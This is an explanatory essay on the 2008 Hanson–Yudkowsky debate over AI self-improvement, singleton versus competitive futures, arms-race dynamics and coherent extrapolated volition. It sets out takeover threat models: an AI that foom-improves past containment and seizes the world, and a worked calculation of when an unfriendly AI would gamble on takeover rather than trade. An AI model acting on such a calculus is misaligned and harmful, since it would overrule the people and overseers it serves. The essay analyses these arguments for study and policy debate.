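# One dominant AI or many competitors: temperament and forecast in the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

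## The 2008 debate and the two futures it compared

In November and December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Most of the posts concern speed: whether an AI able to improve its own design would do so within days, and whether anyone else would have time to catch up. They also disagreed throughout about who would hold power. Yudkowsky expected that one AI would probably end up able to overrule everyone else, and hoped people could build it to be benevolent. Hanson expected many competing parties and wanted that competition to continue. Yudkowsky called a future with no single authority "obviously abhorrent". Hanson thought a plan to build such an authority sounded like a declaration of war on the rest of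 the world.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky worked as a research fellow, later collected the posts in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson was by then an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts, and some of the sharpest points in the exchange come from readers' comments. The argument continued well past 2008, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* indexes the posts and their sequels.

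| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2008 | Yudkowsky and Hanson exchange first posts on how fast growth could become after an AI breakthrough |
| 12–16 November 2008 | Hanson opens the main debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world |
| 22 November 2008 | Hanson sets out his own forecast in "Emulations Go Foom" |
| 29 November 2008 | Hanson attacks the idea of a technology race to the death in "Total Tech Wars" |
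| 30 November 2008 | Yudkowsky replies with "Singletons Rule OK"; Hanson summarises Yudkowsky's forecast in "Stuck In Throat" |
| December 2008 | Both men write closing posts, Yudkowsky's last being "Not Taking Over the World" |
| June 2011 | They debate in person at Jane Street Capital |
| 2013 | The book appears, with a transcript of the 2011 debate |
| 2014 and 2017 | Hanson publishes "I Still Don't Get Foom"; three years later the two argue over what the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero implies |

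### Foom, and Yudkowsky's forecast

"Foom" is the debaters' word for a very fast rise in an AI's capability through self-improvement. Yudkowsky's argument for it starts from what he calls an optimization process, meaning anything that can find the rare good designs in a vast space of mostly useless ones. Natural selection does this with animals, and engineers do it with cars. In both cases the searcher stays almost fixed while its products accumulate. Natural selection made cats, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. A few innovations did improve the search itself (he names sex, writing and science), and progress then sped up. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would have no fixed part, so it could use every gain in ability to make the next one.

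Yudkowsky gave a rough illustration of the difference that feedback makes. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, its position x obeys dx/dt = c and grows linearly. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already gone, then dx/dt = kx, and the solution is the exponential x = x₀eᵏᵗ. Yudkowsky warned that he had written this in a hurry, and the example alone does not establish his argument. Economies already grow exponentially without anyone rewriting human brains, and he allowed that growth can accelerate without deep self-improvement. The argument depends on how steep the curve gets. He claimed that any reasonable curve fitted to the history of life and technology, once the output feeds back into the optimizer, will either be flat, because the AI is too weak to improve itself much, or become a foom.

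Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's account of history. Judged by growth rates, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry look like steps of similar size, but Yudkowsky's scheme seemed to require the first to be much larger than the other two. Yudkowsky replied that he had never held that an innovation's impact is proportional to its depth. He meant only that history so far shows what happens without a fully self-improving optimizer, and that adding one should make a very large difference.

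Even if AI changed the world in a week, power might still be spread around if every laboratory's system improved at the same rate. The dispute over dominance therefore depends on a local takeoff, which is a foom inside one project while everyone else stays behind. Hanson treated this as a question about variance, meaning how much better the best competitor will be than the second best. He listed factors that widen the gap, such as designs that turn on a few crucial choices and early wins that make later wins easier, and factors that narrow it, such as leaked information, shared standards and firms that buy inputs from each other. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had about as good a start on a self-improving toolset as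 anyone has had, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed without having displaced anyone. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, since Engelbart's tools never improved the minds that were using them. The case shows that a good head start with tools is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can alter its own intelligence, which is what the two men disagreed about.

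The most compact statement of Yudkowsky's forecast is a summary by Hanson, his opponent in the debate, dated 30 November. In Hanson's summary, people will probably get a human-level AI sometime in the next few decades, through a less capable AI that makes itself smarter. The process starts slowly and quietly, then takes the system from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week. The AI can improve faster than society because it can change its basic mental architecture and people cannot change theirs. Once it is much smarter than people, nobody can contain it, and it will take the world if it wants to. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on what it wants. Its behaviour while it is still weak is poor evidence of its goals, so its builders need a better way to know them before its rise begins.

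This is why Yudkowsky was interested in friendly AI, an AI whose final goals and behaviour are reliably good for people. (Choosing those goals is a further problem, for which he had a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition.) The word "friendly" caused a disagreement within days of the debate's opening. Hanson had called an innovation "unfriendly" when it lets one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than every rival can be perfectly friendly if it neither kills people nor orders them about. He asked whether Hanson was assuming that a superior position automatically produces domineering behaviour. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. His wording may have been only a slip, but it placed the danger in the position of power, while Yudkowsky places it in the motives of whoever holds that position. This difference returns throughout the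 debate. Two weeks later, Hanson still said he would need to know better what friendliness meant before he could be sure whether it was possible.

### Ems, and Hanson's forecast

In Hanson's scenario, researchers scan a particular human brain in enough detail to model its cells in software, and the model should talk, reason and work as the original person does. He first called such a copy a "bot", then proposed "em", short for emulation. Yudkowsky accepted the word but wondered what had been wrong with "uploads". Ems matter economically because a firm can make as many copies of a skilled worker as it can pay for computers to run, and can run them faster than a human brain.

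In Hanson's scenario, investors hold back until a project with a one per cent chance of success costs less than about a billion dollars, and then dozens of groups try. Most fail. The first success attracts enormous funding, and because few approaches to emulation exist and information leaks, Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first team to emulate a brain need not be the first to sell ems or to make them cheap, since lowering the price takes thousands of small improvements and dealings with suppliers, marketers and regulators. The winners might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he could not see the leader taking over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

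Hanson, like Yudkowsky, forecast radical change. Of the technological disruptions he thought more likely than not, he expected ems to bring the largest, and he thought they would push the whole economy into a new and faster mode of growth, as farming and industry had done. In their June exchange, Yudkowsky put Hanson's estimate at an economy that doubles every month. Hanson also admitted that the path could be rough. If scanning and cell modelling mature while computers are still expensive, ems displace workers gradually as computing gets cheaper. If one group solves the last part of the modelling when computers are already cheap, that group could gain enormous wealth all at once. He thought AI written by hand was very hard to build, and he expected the knowledge it needs to accumulate slowly. So the two men were forecasting different machines as well as different distributions of power,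 and readers can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other.

Shulman argued that ems could also lead to a single dominant power. He imagined a nation that runs the em project in secret, scans only loyal experts, tests copies of them exhaustively and restores the copies from old files whenever their views begin to drift. Millions of workers with identical aims then improve the technology at great speed, and the nation ends up ruling the planet without any self-rewriting AI. Hanson replied that projects seeking profit would pick people for sanity and earning power, that such people are rarely fanatically loyal, and that fights between twins are reason to doubt that copies would hold a cartel together. Shulman thought a government that understood the stakes would never leave the project to a profit-seeking firm. Neither had evidence about how copies of one person behave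 towards each other, since nobody has ever made any. The exchange does show that predicting ems is not enough to predict competition.

### What counts as a singleton

The term for the first of the two futures, "singleton", comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In November 1998, while still looking for a good definition, he told a mailing list that a singleton need not be a single mind and had more to do with efficiency on a global scale (Bostrom 1998). For contrast, he cited a paper by Hanson in which colonists waste the resources of space in a race to claim them. He wrote that such waste could not happen under a singleton.

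Bostrom (2005) defined the term a few years later in *What is a Singleton?*, a short paper that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. A singleton is any world order with one "decision-making agency" at the top. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere.

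Bostrom spends much of the paper explaining that a singleton need not be a dictatorship. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton can contain many kinds of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might guarantee security and carry out a few other minimal tasks of government so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, wasteful races to colonise space, extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technology, and evolutionary pressure towards bad outcomes. He also warned of the danger of depending on a single regime. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and foreign examples may inspire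 reform. None of this can happen in a bad singleton, which might be permanently stable. Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

Yudkowsky used the term for the decision maker, whereas Bostrom had used it for the whole order. This slight shift is natural when the example is an AI, but it makes the idea sound more like a ruler than the paper requires. Each of Yudkowsky's three examples fits the definition with some qualification.

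His first case was a superintelligence that has nanotechnology and does not share it. Nanotechnology here means machines that build things molecule by molecule, including more of themselves. If the AI uses its lead to keep everyone else from acquiring such machines, nobody can threaten it and it decides who controls what territory, so it is a singleton. If it leaves the others alone, states go on making their own decisions and may in time catch up, so the AI only had the chance to become a singleton. Yudkowsky allowed for this by defining a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local party the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not that party takes it.

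The second was a federated world government with its own military. If the member states keep forces that could defeat the federal one, or could leave, the federation lacks the power to put down threats to its supremacy and is in effect an alliance. If it can enforce its decisions on every member, it is a singleton even though the members settle most of their affairs themselves.

The strangest example was a "galactic operating system" whose root account, which can override every other user, is controlled by an 80 per cent vote of the population. The highest authority is a voting procedure rather than a person or machine, and just over a fifth of the voters can block any use of the account. The system still counts as a single dominant power because no one inside can build a rival to it, provided that it goes on protecting itself while the voters disagree. The example is useful because a person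 could oppose every dictatorship on principle and still find this tolerable. One reader, however, replied that democratic control did not reassure him, since democracies can be rushed into disaster and somebody has to write the first constitution.

### Competition with laws

Decentralized competition, in the sense that fits Hanson's position, is the opposite of a singleton. It is a world of many independent powers, none able to overrule the rest. They may be very unequal, and they may share laws, courts and property rights, as they do in Hanson's picture, which is therefore not anarchy. Most conflicts in modern societies, he wrote, take place within "systems of peace and property", where the winners rarely do others much harm by spending what they have won. He wanted em firms to seek profits for their shareholders and to depend on one another, because each expected the rest to do likewise.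 In this world, regulators approve products, firms answer for the damage they cause, and antitrust rules may stop a few companies from winning too much. Whether such law could protect ordinary people among far more capable competitors is a separate and harder question.

In Hanson's future, no one can enforce rules on everyone. Readers asked him whether ems would be slaves. A law might ban cheap ems, or permit only those born with enough wealth to live at leisure. But without "global and draconian enforcement", Hanson answered, the profits would create a large black market, and huge numbers of poor ems would exist despite the law. Some might be legal slaves, some debtors who could be repossessed, and some free minds renting their bodies. He said he preferred free ems but predicted that local politics would decide.

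Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same observation. He argued that any future that successfully prohibits slavery or child abuse must have some way of preventing agents from doing certain things with their computing power. This led him to a more moderate position than the title "Singletons Rule OK" suggests. He held that a satisfactory future needs, if not a singleton, then "certain stable global properties" strong enough to prevent the waste of the cosmic commons (the unowned resources of space), the decay of life into bare, grasping replication at the frontier, and the torture of vast numbers of captive minds in private star systems. He took the first two dangers from Hanson's own papers.

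Hanson made a partial concession too, replying that it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose the kind they wanted. He worried instead about the total war that creating one might require.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post then raised a case that is hard to classify under either definition. One of them, Russell, thought the private torturer was an easy problem that needed no world government, because a hundred concerned neighbours could force him to stop by aiming star-powered lasers at him. Shulman answered that Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a broadly shared moral code with provisions for its own spread and defence, so Russell's case did not show that a singleton was unnecessary. Russell replied that if the term is that broad, we already live in a singleton, and nobody will object to keeping that feature of today's world.

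Bostrom's text supports Shulman only in part. Bostrom wrote that a moral code counts, but only if it prescribes enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. Existing norms against murder and slavery fall well short of this. Governments that endorse them still arm against one another, and no agency assigns territory, so we do not live in a singleton. The neighbours with lasers would not form one either if they agreed only that nobody may run a torture chamber. They would be independent powers enforcing one rule, so the world would have one of Yudkowsky's global properties without a single authority.

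That holds only if the arrangement works, and Yudkowsky and Shulman gave reasons to doubt that it would. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know, since nobody can see suffering minds by looking at a star system from outside. Russell thought that a healthy society could keep verifiable accounts of how its members use resources. Shulman added that punishment uses up resources, and that colonists whom competition has selected for expansion would not give them up; Russell replied that the punishers could seize some of the offender's wealth. With each fix, the neighbours inspect more, share more procedures and confiscate more, so they look more like a government. The definitions settle only the clear cases. In the many cases between them, a person who dislikes singletons and a person who demands global guarantees could in principle be describing the same world.

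Yudkowsky found this odd, because he did not think that his real values and Hanson's were strongly opposed, yet their emotional commitments seemed to him to point in opposite directions. "But why?" he asked. His readers offered conflicting explanations. Miller thought that Hanson was talking about the years just after the first ems and Yudkowsky about the time after a foom, so their views would not conflict if the gap between the two events was long enough. If so, they disagreed only about what would happen. Shulman suspected that they disagreed about what is good. Hanson seemed to him to count the total satisfaction of preferences, which favours a crowded future, while Yudkowsky cared more about the average life and expected his own moral views to change. Hanson answered that he had not been setting out a moral position at all.

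The reader who distrusted the 80 per cent vote replied differently. He wrote that government with absolute power terrified him absolutely, and that he would take contending powers and many incidental casualties over any singleton he could think of. This is a reaction to concentrated power itself, the kind of lasting inclination people carry from one political question to the next. It draws on no forecast of growth rates and little moral theory. Hanson's preference may rest on something similar, and Yudkowsky's on an equally settled fear of having nobody in charge. That depends on what each man would want if he came to believe the other's forecast.

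## Is a plan to build a dominant AI a declaration of war?

Hanson feared that a singleton might require a war as early as 29 November 2008, when he published "Total Tech Wars" after two remarks alarmed him. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that gets copied researchers running on computer chips one day before anyone else. If nanotechnology already existed, those researchers might be working at a million times human speed within hours. The state could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick. Shulman had written that a state with a lead in ems and a loyal em population could disarm the world's dictatorships.

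Hanson argued that anyone can describe the arrival of a new technology as a conflict, because every new technology makes some people richer than others and leaves a few worse off. Anyone can also describe a conflict as a total war, in which a side believes that its opponents want total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that whatever one party gains the other loses. People who believe this stop cooperating with the other side, tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and put everything into growth and fighting. They need not fight right away, since their best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn their wealth into weapons only at the end. Hanson called total war a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because it exists exactly when any substantial group believes that it exists.

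In a total tech war, each side treats one invention as the decisive battle, shares none of it and races to get it first. People are prone to treat large inventions this way because they make a contest less predictable, which frightens whoever is ahead and encourages whoever is behind. Hanson could find no other link between ems (whole-brain emulations) and war. He argued that anyone who expects ems to produce a total war must say what makes them different, unless all big technologies produce total wars. He accepted that people with good evidence of others' hostility might have to respond in kind. But he asked them not to treat discussion alone as strong evidence, and not to discuss a technology in ways that others could reasonably take as a threat. He also suspected that governments are biased, overestimating both the advantage of moving first and the damage when somebody else leads, and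 he pointed to the "vast graveyard" of wasteful government projects that began as races.

The claim that belief is enough to make a total war is partly true by definition, since Hanson defines such a war by what a side believes. His practical advice also depends on other people noticing those beliefs and responding to them. Shulman shared Hanson's horror of total war but thought accurate discussion had benefits to weigh against the risk. If a lead in ems really would let one state disarm the others, people who avoid the subject lose the chance to negotiate about it in advance.

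### The declaration and the ant

In the comments on "Singletons Rule OK", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with the posts, Hanson used this argument against Yudkowsky's own project. He said that telling the world you are building an AI to take it over sounded like declaring total war on everyone else. He granted that the builders might seek the widest possible coalition, might design the AI not to favour them, and might feel that rival projects had forced them to act, but he said it still sounded like war. He added that on Yudkowsky's assumptions he might join the coalition himself. A week later he wrote that most people who thought such a plan could succeed would see it as an act of war, however benevolent its builders said the AI would be.

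Yudkowsky compared his own views with Hanson's definition of total war. He admitted that he would not surrender to the world, but he did not think all dealings with it were zero-sum. He cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and he approved of both dissent and luxury. He also said that in a total war somebody must eventually stab somebody in the throat, and his project had not done so. This shows that he did not hold warlike beliefs, but it does not answer Hanson's point that any substantial group can start a total war by believing in one. People who hear about the plan may start one even if Yudkowsky does not believe in it.

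Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant without much effort would not call it total war, though an ant that understood what was happening might. But the person will suffer if he shows that he means to squash the ant and has greatly underestimated what it can do in return. Hanson concluded that if new AIs cannot easily take over the world, projects that announce plans to do so could still cause serious conflict.

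Hanson thought announcing such a plan was dangerous if his own forecast was right and takeover was hard, but it is also dangerous under Yudkowsky's forecast. Even a project that will eventually be unstoppable is easy to stop while its staff are still writing code, so everyone who believes the announcement has a reason to act early. The danger depends on how many people believe the announcement. Nobody attacked Yudkowsky's institute, but that is weak evidence against Hanson, since he thought most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky and so had nothing to fear from him. Hanson also wrote that if most of the world agreed with Yudkowsky, governments would probably regulate AI development as severely as they regulate nuclear weapons.

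Several of these premises are forecasts, which evidence could in principle correct. Hanson predicted how people would react to a takeover plan they found credible, and that neither ems nor AI has any special tendency to produce a single winner. But his view that a takeover is warlike even when the AI does not favour its builders is an attitude. It matches his earlier use of "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates the rest, which Yudkowsky had objected to. One reader sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that if the AI treats people outside the coalition exactly as it treats those inside, nobody loses anything by staying out, and there is no way to interpret staying out as war. Whether people find that reassuring has little to do with how fast an AI improves.

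### Winner-take-all and the three landscapes

Yudkowsky said he would never have dreamed of calling his scenario a "total tech war", a phrase he thought might itself provoke violence. He called it "winner-take-all" and insisted that the term describes a technology, not a moral stance. A party with the option of becoming a singleton does not have to hurt anyone, and the competitors might remove the option in advance, for instance through a binding agreement enforced by continuous monitoring or by inspecting each other's source code.

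He then described three kinds of ground for a race. On smooth ground, nobody wins everything even if all the participants keep their work secret. On steep ground, the result depends on sharing. If the participants hoard their discoveries, one of them pulls ahead as its advantage compounds, and it dominates the rest. For example, a project that improves 2 per cent a week faster than its rival is 2.8 times as capable after a year and nearly eight times as capable after two. If they pool their discoveries, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate. On ground with cliffs, even if the participants share everything up to some date, the next discovery still gives one of them the option of taking over the world. A participant might also stop sharing and accumulate private advantages while it watches what the others publish. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably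 lies on steep ground and that AI lies among the cliffs.

From this he concluded that expectations can fulfil themselves only on steep ground. He was right about the expectation that there will be one winner. It makes no difference on smooth ground, where secrecy cannot produce a winner, or among cliffs, where openness cannot prevent one. On steep ground, people who expect their rivals to hoard will hoard too, and someone becomes dominant who otherwise would not have. Yudkowsky had similarly written two weeks earlier that competitors share less if they imagine a race to the Holy Grail than if they expect gradual gains.

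Hanson's prophecy, however, was about war, which can break out in any of Yudkowsky's three landscapes. Even in a smooth landscape, two states that wrongly expect a single winner can sabotage each other's laboratories and suffer all the harms of a race for a prize that doesn't exist. In a landscape with cliffs, talk doesn't create the option of taking over, but it can affect how many projects try, how much testing they skip and whether anyone attacks first. With his three landscapes, Yudkowsky therefore answers the claim that the winner-take-all outcome is only a product of bad framing, but not the worry about what frightened people might do.

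Hanson said he would need "a damn good additional argument" to believe that AI is far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. He later considered a case in which researchers found twenty deep insights into AI design, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so helped the team find the next. The system would then be about a million times as effective (2²⁰), but he thought this was still nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He also saw no sign of such a sequence in AI research, where he found endless variations on a few old designs.

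### What widens or narrows a lead

Two weeks earlier, in a post called "Friendliness Factors", Hanson had listed fifteen factors that could help predict how far one project will get ahead of its rivals. His example was several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone.

| Effect on the gap | Hanson's factors |
|---|---|
| Widen it | Unequal resources; early wins that make later wins easier; something valuable that is cheap to seize and defend; long or costly effort before anyone compares results; quality that turns on a few crucial choices; laws that stop competitors from sharing |
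| Narrow it | Firms that need inputs from each other; leaked information; shared standards; antitrust action |
| Can go either way | More competitors, which bring the second best closer to the best but put the best further above the average; shares in each other, which make owners more tolerant of a gap and readier to share information; buyers' sensitivity to quality |
| Affect who survives the gap | Separate niches, which may let every competitor survive; users' preference for one common product, whatever its quality |

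Hanson drew some comfort from history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced far less inequality between competitors. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, in part because people had come to share more standards. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added some of his own. He cared most about "recursivity", his name here for the feedback behind a foom. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and he did not see why an AI should gain more from its earlier successes than a human team with good tools. The factors have no weights, so the two men could agree on almost all of them and still disagree about how much inequality to expect.

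Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also make leaks central to their case in *Against racing to AGI*. They doubt that any state can easily obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate its rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most mental work at least as well as the best people.) A system at capability level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader would therefore have to get far ahead and stay there, even though its rivals could steal its model. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and only the highest level withstands a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They don't consider these arguments conclusive, because security may improve and an AI that speeds up its own development might open a large gap. But such rapid development would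 also make it more likely that no state controls the leading system.

### Trade for 10 or take over for 1,000

Yudkowsky gave the example of an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive lead. Sharing its technology and trading with everyone else is worth 10 to it, and taking over the universe is worth 1,000. He expected it to take over and could not see how anyone could reasonably disagree. Hanson answered that an AI that sees itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". However, the AI in the example would take over even without seeing itself as at war. It needs only to value taking over more than trading and have no other reason to hold back.

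In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is certain to succeed. If it instead succeeds with probability p and gains nothing if it fails, takeover is worth trying when 1,000p is greater than 10, that is, when p is above 1 per cent.

Hanson offered a reason for hope in his post "Wrapping Up", where he wrote that people manage to cooperate on the largest scales partly because they are averse to risk. A risk-averse agent gets less from each extra unit of resources than from the one before. Suppose that the value of resources grows only as their square root. Trading is then worth √10, or about 3.2, and takeover is worth √1,000, or about 31.6, so the AI needs a chance above 10 per cent. If value grows as the fourth root, which is a stronger aversion, the threshold rises to about 32 per cent. (These sums treat 10 and 1,000 as amounts of resources. Yudkowsky counted in "utilons", units of value to the AI,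 and on that reading his numbers already allow for any dislike of risk.)

So risk aversion can make an AI refuse a gamble it is likely to lose, but it gives no protection once the AI is nearly sure of winning. Other people can change the odds or make losing worse. If the AI loses 1,000 in a failed attempt instead of nothing, even an AI with no aversion to risk needs a chance of success above 50.5 per cent to make trying worthwhile. Rivals who can defend themselves and retaliate can impose that sort of loss. Hanson's appeal to risk aversion is therefore stronger in the world he expected, where no project is far ahead, than in the one Yudkowsky described, where one project suddenly gets far ahead.

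The result also depends on what the AI wants. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, doubling its resources always doubles their value to it, and its threshold for attempting takeover stays at 1 per cent. If its goals are easy to satisfy, so that 10 units of resources already give it 95 per cent of everything it could want, it should not gamble on takeover unless its chance of success is above 95 per cent. We can't infer from human risk aversion which kind of goal a machine will have. If many projects build AIs, people have to worry about the AI most willing to gamble.

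### Buying shares in a rival

Hanson suggested practical ways to soften a race. He took one from the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who want to profit from the First World War. Whoever has lent a nation the most money controls it. When another nation threatens, a banker can either fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson thought conflicting groups in a modern economy could do much the same by buying shares in each other. He also suggested that AI projects could merge or agree to share information.

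Cross-ownership might work because it reduces how much a laboratory loses by coming second. Suppose two laboratories are competing for a prize worth 1,000 and the loser gets nothing. If each owns 30 per cent of the other, the winner keeps 700 and the loser receives 300, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks from 1,000 to 400. Each then has less reason to cut corners and more reason to help the other. Where an early lead would otherwise grow quickly, this could be enough, because sharing discoveries would keep either laboratory from pulling away. Hanson thought the main obstacle was the distrust that affects all human cooperation.

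Cross-ownership is worth much less if one project can suddenly become powerful enough to overrule everyone, because no court could then make it pay its shareholders. Sharing information does not help either if the decisive discovery comes afterward. Shareholders also cannot collect from an AI that ignores its makers. Hanson treated this as a separate problem, which he called product friendliness, and Yudkowsky told him at once that it was the one that worried him. The laboratories could build the agreement to share gains into the AI itself only if they knew how to give it goals that last through a long series of changes to its own design, and Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know how to do that. Cross-ownership could still calm the competitors before any of them gains such power, provided that they trust each other to pay.

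### Does talk of a race bring one about?

Hanson's claim that people can talk themselves into a total war can now be compared with a real case, the rivalry between the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe an American belief that the two countries are already racing to build AI that far surpasses people. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The three see much less sign of a race in China's public statements and actions, and none of the secrecy and control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they think China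 may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, which is very close to what Hanson warned of in 2008.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the mechanism as a game between two countries, each of which decides whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They first gave the lone racer 4, which makes racing the best choice whatever the other country does. They lowered the figure to 3 because they doubt that racing brings a decisive advantage, and concluded that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country that sees even a small chance that its rival will race still does slightly better by racing, since it gains 1 if the rival races and loses nothing if the rival doesn't. If racing alone gave only 2.5, a country would do better to race only if it thought the chance of its rival racing was above one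 in three. The outcome would then depend on how much the countries suspect each other, as it does in Hanson's account. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. Their figures also leave out the possibility that human extinction is far worse than defeat, which would count further against racing.

In 2008 Hanson blamed biased judgement and careless talk, but recent writers point to people who profit from the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the arms-race framing helps American AI firms win backing from their own government and perhaps others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that politicians use the race as an argument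 against regulation at home and binding agreements abroad. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, for instance, he said that America would beat China through innovation, not "European-style regulations".

These writers show who uses the language and what those people want, but they do not measure whether it makes a race more likely. Their evidence also overlaps, since Dung is an author of both papers on racing and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on the research behind the Transformer article. Some evidence suggests that the talk has had limited effect. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, steps that a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to take.

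Some people accept the danger and want to race because of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States. They think China might hold back, because officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country can lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival. But they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

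In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening any such project with sabotage, cyberattack and, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this works only if the governments concerned already believe that such a project would be extremely dangerous or would bring a decisive advantage. They also warn that a government might fire on a rival's data centre because it wrongly believes the rival is training a powerful new system there, and so risk a nuclear war.

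## Whose values would a friendly AI carry, and who would control it?

Rivals would have less reason to attack a project to build a dominant AI if they believed the AI would treat them fairly. In 2008 Hanson and a reader of the blog gave different reasons for doubting that it would. Hanson thought the builders would impose their own values on everyone else, however good those values were. The reader thought absolute power would corrupt whoever controlled the AI. These objections need separate answers, because honest builders could still impose their values, and a team that had written admirable goals for its AI could decide at the last moment not to use them.

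### "A God to rule us all"

In "Two Visions Of Heritage", posted on 9 December 2008, Hanson compared what he and Yudkowsky expected the future to inherit from the past. In Hanson's account, the inheritance is everything that competition has accumulated so far, from the design of cells and human minds to the habits of hunting, farming and industry. People move to newer and faster parts of this inheritance when they can, as they once moved from hunting to farming, and their beliefs and values change as they do, with no one in charge of the result.

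Hanson then described his understanding of Yudkowsky's view. A team of geniuses, probably alive today, builds the AI that takes over the world. The AI works everything out again from raw data, so it can erase all earlier inheritance except its own design and the team's "loves", or whatever the team wants it to care about. The result, in the post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, is "a God to rule us all". Hanson thought the team would probably tell this god to love its makers, their descendants, their associates and their values. If the makers were unwise, the universe would become a random horror.

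Yudkowsky protested that this did not represent his views "even poorly". He asked what good thing in Hanson's future would come about even if almost nobody valued it. If nothing would, he thought people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as he expected it to be, not as he wanted it. As an example of changed values, he imagined ems who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them live on, which didn't seem terrible to him. So competition would also replace many present values, but no particular group would choose the replacements.

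Two days later Yudkowsky said that the builders of a friendly AI should not impose their personal values on it or give it a list of things they think are good ideas, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He was exasperated because he had been repeating this since 2004, when he proposed an alternative.

### How the 2004 proposal works

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts from the difference between what a person asks for and what he wants. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He proposes that a friendly AI should work out humankind's volition and act on it where people's volitions agree.

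To do this, the AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict what they would want after four changes.

| Change | What the AI tries to predict | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| People know more | What they would want if they had the facts right | Fred asks for box B |
| They think faster | What they would want after more or better thinking | A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds a simpler way |
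| They are more the people they wish they were | What they would want without motives they reject in themselves | Fred says he must kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified |
| They have grown up farther together | What they would want after living and arguing with other people | The AI does not predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell |

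Next, the AI estimates how much it can trust each prediction. Yudkowsky suggested three measures, which he expected to replace with better ones. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the news about box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other volitions, and others would be incomprehensible to him.

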